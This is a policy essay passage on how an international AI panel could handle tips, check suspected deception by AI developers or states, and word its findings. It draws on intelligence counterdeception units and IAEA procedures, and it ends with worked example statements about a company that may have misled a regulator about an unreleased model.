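American intelligence agencies have twice built up units to look for deception and then let them decline, according to Bruce. The first revival came under William Casey, director of central intelligence from 1981 to 1987. With strong support from the White House and a Senate committee, the CIA created a group of fewer than ten analysts in 1982 and a training course in 1985. After Casey left, managers moved the analysts to other work and reused their posts.

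James Woolsey, director from 1993 to 1995, found that the course no longer existed and compared this to a navy that doesn't teach its sailors to swim. He ordered the agencies to rebuild. A new committee coordinated the work, and a graduate program trained more than 750 people between 2002 and 2015. But Bruce thinks that most of the capability was declining soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

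Bruce gives three reasons for the decline. The work involved collecting information, analyzing it and catching spies, so it didn't fit neatly into any department. Managers decided that every analyst was now a deception analyst and that specialists were unnecessary. And deceptions come to light so rarely that funding went to more immediate threats.

Such units also make enemies, because discovering a deception usually means showing that a colleague made a mistake. Bruce credits an analyst who had recently taken the CIA's course with discovering that Libya had staged the fire at Rabta. Publishing the finding was controversial because it showed that earlier intelligence reports were wrong. The 1982 group had met resistance from the start. Operations officers didn't want another office studying the KGB, and a few managers thought the group pandered to conservative politicians. At a conference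 of about 75 senior officials and experts in 1984, believers and skeptics argued for two days about whether the Soviet Union practiced strategic deception, and hardly anyone changed sides.

Bruce wants the units restored, but some of his arguments go too far. He found that successful denial contributed to all eight major intelligence failures he examined, and deception to six. But he looked only at failures, so his figures can't be used to estimate how often analysts wrongly suspected deception. Excessive suspicion was part of the problem in one of the eight, the overestimate of Iraq's weapons. He also writes that gaps in intelligence on important targets "happen on purpose". An AI assessor who believed that would treat every unpublished test score as concealment.

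He proposes three arrangements: a separate unit, a small cell that supports several teams, or specialists inside each team. For an international AI panel, the cell is probably best. A panel of 40 part-time members can't staff a separate unit, and a lone specialist inside a team would have to criticize the people they work with every day. Two or three people could serve all the working groups and report directly to the chairs, who should protect them when they find an embarrassing mistake.

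The cell could instead be too quick to suspect deception. Heuer expected people assigned to watch for something to overestimate its probability. He favored a counterdeception staff but warned against letting it become an elite or a permanent devil's advocate. Rotating the cell's members every year or two would help. It would also help to record the suspicions the cell clears as well as those it confirms, because a cell that gets credit only for finding deception has an incentive to keep reporting it.

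### How nuclear inspectors handle tips

States often accuse one another of hiding nuclear work, so the IAEA has had to develop a procedure for handling these accusations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) identifies four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. It investigated Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In the fourth state, Iraq, inspectors had special powers from the UN Security Council. No nuclear treaty obliges intelligence agencies to share what they know, and they do so inconsistently.

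The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes how the agency handles a tip. Specialists judge whether it is credible and technically sound, and compare it with the state's declarations, inspection results and open sources. If the concern remains, the IAEA always begins by raising it with the state, perhaps in a letter asking for clarification. It may follow up with a visit or an inspection. A team responsible for that state evaluates all the information together. The team's division, a departmental committee and a separate quality-review section then check its report.

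The IAEA said that some tips lacked credibility, others were accurate, and it resolved the concern in most cases. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how many tips were false.

Asking a state for an explanation can be useful even when the state lies, because a false answer, unlike a refusal, gives inspectors something to check. In Baker's account, the IAEA asked Syria why it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite. Syria replied that the barite was for radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after a building suspected of housing a secret reactor was destroyed.

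The IAEA's stronger powers are harder to use. Under its basic agreements it can demand a special inspection, but it rarely does, and it didn't in Syria even after Israel bombed the suspected reactor. States that have signed an Additional Protocol must give inspectors much wider access, including to places the state hasn't declared as nuclear sites. Inspectors can wipe surfaces in those places and test the samples for traces of nuclear material.

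*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can reveal a harmful AI system in advance. An AI assessor who receives a tip will therefore depend more on documents, interviews and the subject's explanation than an arms inspector would.

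Tips also cause political trouble. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reports that Russian diplomats complained of "intelligence-driven" safeguards after the IAEA suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Russia had its own interests in Iran, but others have made similar complaints. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, said in an interview by Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that relying on intelligence from certain states had politicized the agency's work. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a call for the Board to adopt rules on how states supply intelligence and how the agency handles it.

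Crisis Group reported that Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, answered critics by saying that the agency takes no information "at face value". That policy addresses false tips but not selective reporting. States report their rivals and protect their friends, so an agency could verify every tip perfectly and still investigate only one side.

### What an AI assessor could do with a tip

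The EU comes closest to having a similar procedure for AI. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk to the EU. The alert must give the facts and the reasons for concern. The Office can then talk to the provider or use its legal powers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge complaints, and in November 2025 the Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But these routes exist to enforce European law, so they would be little help with a secret military program in another country.

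The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel includes no procedure for receiving tips or obtaining explanations, but the panel could adopt its own written rules, as could the International AI Safety Report. Staff could log each tip with the provider's name, how the provider claims to know, and what the provider would gain if people believed it. They could require corroboration from a source that neither the provider nor the subject controls before including the tip in any finding. They could also ask the subject about the tip privately, without revealing details that would identify a whistleblower.

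If the subject refused to answer, the panel could pass the matter to a body with better access, such as the AI Office or a national testing institute. Publishing a yearly count of tips received, cleared, confirmed and left open would show whether the panel investigated all countries by the same standard. It would also provide the false alarm rate that the IAEA's account lacks.

### Wording the finding

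A panel that can't complete an investigation still has to report something, and vague phrases such as "serious concerns remain" let readers assume the worst. Heuer noted that people interpret words like "likely" differently, so a finding about probability should include a number. The following sentences continue the example of the company and the 40 flaws.

The first reports only a lack of access:

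> "As of December 1, 2026, the panel cannot determine whether the company has an unreleased model that finds serious software flaws on its own, because the company declined two written requests to test its internal models."

The panel needs copies of the requests and replies, and confirmation that the requests reached someone who could grant them. It should also say what it last verified and when. For example, in a September 2026 report on Iran's enriched uranium, the IAEA dated its estimate of 440.9 kilograms to June 13, 2025, and wrote that it couldn't establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

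Stronger language can blur the difference between not knowing and suspecting. In November the IAEA wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant that Iran had declared but not let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Readers can't tell from this whether the agency had new evidence or had simply waited longer. A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over access to its bombed nuclear sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). That is an accusation about motive, but Iran might be hiding something or it might fear that inspectors' findings would help Israel and the United States choose targets for another attack.

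An unexplained incongruity needs a different sentence:

> "The company told a regulator in May that none of its models could find serious software flaws without expert help. By July, its staff had reported 40 such flaws. The panel has found no explanation for the increase."

Before reporting a suspicion, the panel needs the original statement rather than a news summary, and confirmation from the software's maintainers that the flaws were real and serious. It must also ask the company to explain and test the answer. Its report should list the innocent explanations it couldn't rule out, because many readers will take an unexplained mismatch as proof of lying.

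The third sentence makes an accusation:

> "The panel judges that there is about an 80% chance that in May the company had an unreleased model that could find serious flaws on its own, and that the company knowingly told the regulator it did not."

This combines two claims, and the panel needs evidence for both. Records from the model's use, or accounts from two employees with separate access, could establish that the model existed. To show that the company lied, the panel would need something more, such as a test report that reached the people who approved the statement before they sent it. The probability must cover both claims:

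Model existed (95%) and the company knew its statement was false (85% if so): 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 81%

If the second figure were 60%, the total would be 57%, below the 75% threshold for a public accusation in the earlier example. The panel could still report that the statement was probably false, without accusing anyone of lying. The IAEA made a similar choice about Syria. According to Baker's summary, it concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor, a judgment about Syria's actions rather than its officials' honesty.

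An accusation should also include the company's reply, the evidence that would change the panel's conclusion, any dissent among its members and the date of the next review. If that review clears the company, the panel should announce the result as prominently as it announced the accusation.
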